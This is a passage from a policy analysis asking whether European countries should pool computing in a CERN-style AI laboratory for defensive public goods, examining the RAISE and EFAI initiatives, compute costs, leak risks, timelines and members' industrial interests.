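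The partnership that Abecassis and colleagues propose is less closely tied to defensive research. Its members could use their model to repair software or design vaccines without worrying that an American company might withdraw access. But they would be building the model mainly for sovereignty, growth and national security, and work toward those aims would compete with defensive research for the same chips.

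The purpose Frazier proposes would limit the laboratory to research on AI risks. This would exclude vaccines and ordinary software security, and might or might not include verification tools.

A stronger commitment would resemble CERN's ban on military work, which is part of the convention and binds the council. For example, a charter could reserve 40% of both chip-hours and salaries for defensive public goods, and allow a lower share only if every member approves. The charter shouldn't name specific projects, because a list written in 2026 might have put too much into finding software flaws and too little into repairing them. The council could choose the projects each year instead.

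### What has Europe started?

#### RAISE

The Commission launched the Resource for AI Science in Europe (RAISE) in November 2025. EACCNY describes it as a "virtual European institute" that pools computing power, data, talent and research funding from EU countries and companies. "Virtual" means it connects existing institutions and doesn't need its own campus. The pilot has €107 million from Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme.

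The first step is a €3 million project to connect Europe's AI researchers and guide RAISE's development, according to Dataconomy. The Commission plans to include RAISE in the EU's budget for 2028 to 2034. A separate initiative on the use of AI in research will give member states a place to coordinate their part in it, according to the European Commission's *Commission launches Resource for AI Science in Europe*.

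RAISE could plausibly help defensive research by connecting teams, such as one that has wastewater samples and one that trains models to read DNA. But its stated goals are much broader and include competitiveness, technological sovereignty and attracting scientists to Europe. The pilot's whole budget would rent about 6,100 chips for a year at €2 per chip per hour.

Coordination also can't supply a model that no European institution has. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, argues in its *Response to the call for evidence* that European scientists have been slow to adopt AI partly because they lack trustworthy AI built in Europe. The think tank has its own proposal to promote, but a network of universities without a strong model would still have to get one from elsewhere.

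#### The European Future AI Initiative

Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) with the Commission on 2 December 2026. The Élysée's announcement, *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026), presents it as a way to advance European research in "sovereign AI" by combining public computing capacity with private investment.

To pool their computing capacity for EFAI, the countries are preparing a European digital infrastructure consortium, a legal form that lets EU states run digital projects together. The consortium will own a non-profit company that will run the laboratory. According to Libnanews, the company will recruit the researchers, choose the projects and divide the computing time between them. A committee of scientists and entrepreneurs will help choose the laboratory's leaders, its first research topics and the rules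 for allocating public resources.

The founders expect the first phase to have resources worth more than €1 billion. Private partners have promised €800 million over five years in money, computing time and engineering help. The partners include the American chip maker AMD and Schwarz Digits, the computing arm of a German retail group. The announcement doesn't say how much of their contribution will be cash, which the laboratory needs to hire people.

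The seven countries are also considering providing 100 million hours a year on graphics processing units (GPUs), the main type of AI chip, for five years. A year has 8,760 hours, so this equals

100,000,000 / 8,760 ≈ 11,400 chips

running all year. That would be about half the size of JUPITER, Europe's largest public machine, and more than eight times NAIRR's stock of H100-class chips. But the countries haven't said which machines they would use, and an hour on an old chip is worth much less than an hour on a new one.

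At €2 an hour, five years of this computing alone would be worth €1 billion. Private partners account for €800 million of the announced total, so the founders probably valued the public hours at a much lower rate or left some of them out. Either way, EFAI has at most a few hundred million euros a year in resources, which is enough for the hypothetical safety laboratory but a small fraction of what the Centre for Future Generations wanted.

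EFAI's research aims include models of the physical world, new ways for machines to learn, simulation, and tools that speed up scientific discovery. A model of the physical world predicts, for example, how a scene will change after a robot moves something. Super Express' *Polska rusza do wyścigu o sztuczną inteligencję. Powstanie europejskie super laboratorium* gives much the same list. Neither list includes vaccines, secure software or AI verification. The tools for scientific discovery might help vaccine researchers, and better simulation might eventually shorten some tests, but only if the laboratory's leaders choose such projects.

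The founders want EFAI to practise open science and to produce new companies. They haven't yet decided how it will license its results and models, so it isn't clear whether universities or companies outside the project could use them.

### Does AI research need a shared machine?

Physicists gathered at CERN because they needed its accelerators. AI researchers can rent chips almost anywhere, and some experiments, such as those run by Chen and colleagues' agents, need only one chip. A sceptic can reasonably ask why countries should build a joint institution rather than each fund their own researchers and publish the results.

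Even CERN spreads its computing across about 170 centres in more than 40 countries, which store and analyse its data. Europe's AI gigafactories may likewise occupy several sites or cross national borders, according to ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories*.

Abecassis and colleagues reply that training a model costs the same however many countries use it, whereas the cost of serving it rises with the number of users, so each country can pay for its own use. They cite projections that the leading computing cluster will cost $20.6 billion in 2028. Ten countries sharing that bill equally would pay about $2.1 billion each, a tenth of what each would pay to build a similar cluster alone.

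This reply is good for frontier models but weak for most defensive work. If EFAI's seven countries each kept a seventh of its 11,400 chips, a training run that takes a month on all the chips would take about seven months on one country's share. Checking software patches would be hardly any slower, because each country could check different patches.

The case for a shared machine is stronger for verification research, which needs hardware that researchers can take apart. A suitable cluster would cost too much for most university departments, but seven countries could easily share the cost. Working on the same hardware would also let each country's engineers see for themselves whether an attack had succeeded.

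### Would members share the results?

A strong AI model has obvious commercial and military value, unlike the Higgs boson, the particle that CERN's physicists discovered in 2012. Members of an AI laboratory modelled on CERN would therefore be tempted to keep their best ideas at home and take what they could from the others.

They would also have to keep the model from being stolen. Suppose that each member country's staff and contractors have a 2% chance of leaking it in a given year, independently of the others. With five members, the chance of a leak is

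1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 10%

a year, and with twenty members it is 33%. Common security rules might lower the 2%, but adding members would still add risk. The Centre for Future Generations proposes a tiered membership, which would let more countries join while fewer of them had access to the most sensitive technology.

The objection is much weaker for defensive public goods, because they are worth more when more people have them. If Germany gives Poland a repaired software library, German companies that exchange data with Polish ones become safer too. Members also have less commercial advantage to protect when companies can't sell the work.

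The laboratory's charter could adopt CERN's rule on open results, with a narrow exception for details that would mainly help an attacker, such as an unpatched flaw. An outside panel should decide when the exception applies, because members could otherwise use it to hide anything valuable.

### Could it start in time?

CERN took about five years to get from the first public proposals in 1949 to a convention in force, and its first accelerator began running in 1957. AI would change a great deal over eight years. Abecassis and colleagues cite projections that the cost of the leading training run will rise from $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028. If a treaty fixed a laboratory's training budget at the 2025 figure, that budget would pay for less than 8% of a leading run by 2028.

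A laboratory can start work before its treaty takes effect. The countries that founded CERN set up a provisional council in 1952, which chose the site and started designing machines. Workers broke ground in Geneva several months before the convention came into force. EU countries can also avoid a new treaty by using existing legal forms, as the Centre for Future Generations recommends and EFAI's founders are doing.

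Using an existing form doesn't prevent delays, though. France, Germany and the Commission had planned to launch a similar non-profit laboratory in the first quarter of 2026, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *Frontier AI initiative*. Bertuzzi's (2026) *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning* reported that its funding, location and leadership were still undecided in February. The planned laboratory's research priorities closely matched EFAI's, so EFAI is probably the same project under a new name. If so, it launched at least eight months late, and it won't start work until the second quarter of 2027.

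Abecassis and colleagues' plan depends on a timetable that has also slipped. They expected five gigafactories with more than 100,000 chips each by 2027, but companies were still preparing their bids in late 2026.

An international laboratory is therefore a poor way to deal with the backlog of reports facing software maintainers, who could use more money this year. It makes more sense for work that takes many years. Rival governments might need three years or more to accept a verification tool, and researchers could spend a decade preparing prototype vaccines for different virus families. Starting two years late would do less damage to such work, and members' long-term contributions would protect it from changes in any one country's budget.

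### Would it have good enough models?

Abecassis and colleagues estimate that the United States has about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15% and the EU 5%. By their count, American capacity equalled about 1,079,000 H100 chips in October 2025, compared with 79,000 for the rest of the G7. If all of EFAI's computing hours were on H100s, they would equal about 1% of the American total.

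Supporters reply that DeepSeek and Mistral built models fairly close to the best ones with much less money, so a partnership that made good technical choices could do the same. They also point out that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China, so a well-funded project might attract some of them home. But the 87 include people who left those countries long ago and now work for American companies. The laboratory would have to persuade them to give up very high salaries and much larger computing clusters.

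A defensive laboratory could instead buy access to the best models, as Kirgis and colleagues did for their agents, but a supplier or its government might later withdraw that access. At the summit where EFAI was launched, von der Leyen said that the United States and China had restricted access to advanced technologies over the past year, according to Boursorama's *Huit géants industriels européens s'engagent sur des projets* (2026). Seven countries negotiating one contract would be harder to cut off than a single university, though they would still need a fallback.

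Research on the behaviour of frontier models would suffer most from the companies' absence, because the laboratory would have no better access to the models than a university team. Governments would have to make the companies cooperate, and the United States, where most of them are based, might not join.

But countries can take part in a laboratory without becoming members. The United States has never joined CERN as a full member, but it contributed $531 million to the Large Hadron Collider and its detectors. CERN also signed an agreement with the Soviet Union in 1967 that let CERN physicists work at a new Soviet accelerator. Engineers from the United States and China could visit a verification laboratory on similar terms and try to break its tools, even if neither government funded the laboratory.

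International laboratories depend on politics. CERN ended its cooperation with Russia in 2024 because of the war in Ukraine. A verification laboratory would need rules that kept it open to experts from both sides during a crisis, when their governments would most need its verification tools but be least willing to send anyone.

### Would members want their money back?

Governments, including CERN's members, often support research because they expect it to create jobs and companies. CERN buys mainly from companies in its member states and tries to give each country a fair share of the contracts. This policy probably raises some costs, but it doesn't change what the physicists study, because a magnet works the same way whichever country makes it.

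AI research is harder to separate from its industrial benefits because the result may be the product. Boursorama describes the seven countries' collaboration as a way to encourage a new generation of European start-ups. Super Express quotes Poland's deputy digital minister, Dariusz Standerski, as saying that the next breakthroughs in AI must be made in Europe as well as used there. AMD would gain if European researchers became used to writing software for its chips. These supporters may all prefer a model that helps robots handle objects to a free repair for libxml2, which would create no start-up and sell few chips.

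The most practical reply is to let members get their industrial returns from the contracts and part of the research, and to reserve the rest for defence. EFAI's founders could still do this, because they haven't settled the rules for allocating public computing time. If the seven countries supplied equal amounts, each would provide about 14.3 million chip-hours a year, equivalent to some 1,630 chips running continuously. One country could offer its share on the condition that EFAI used it only for defensive public goods. That share would be larger than NAIRR's whole stock of H100-class chips, though the country would also have to pay the people who use it.
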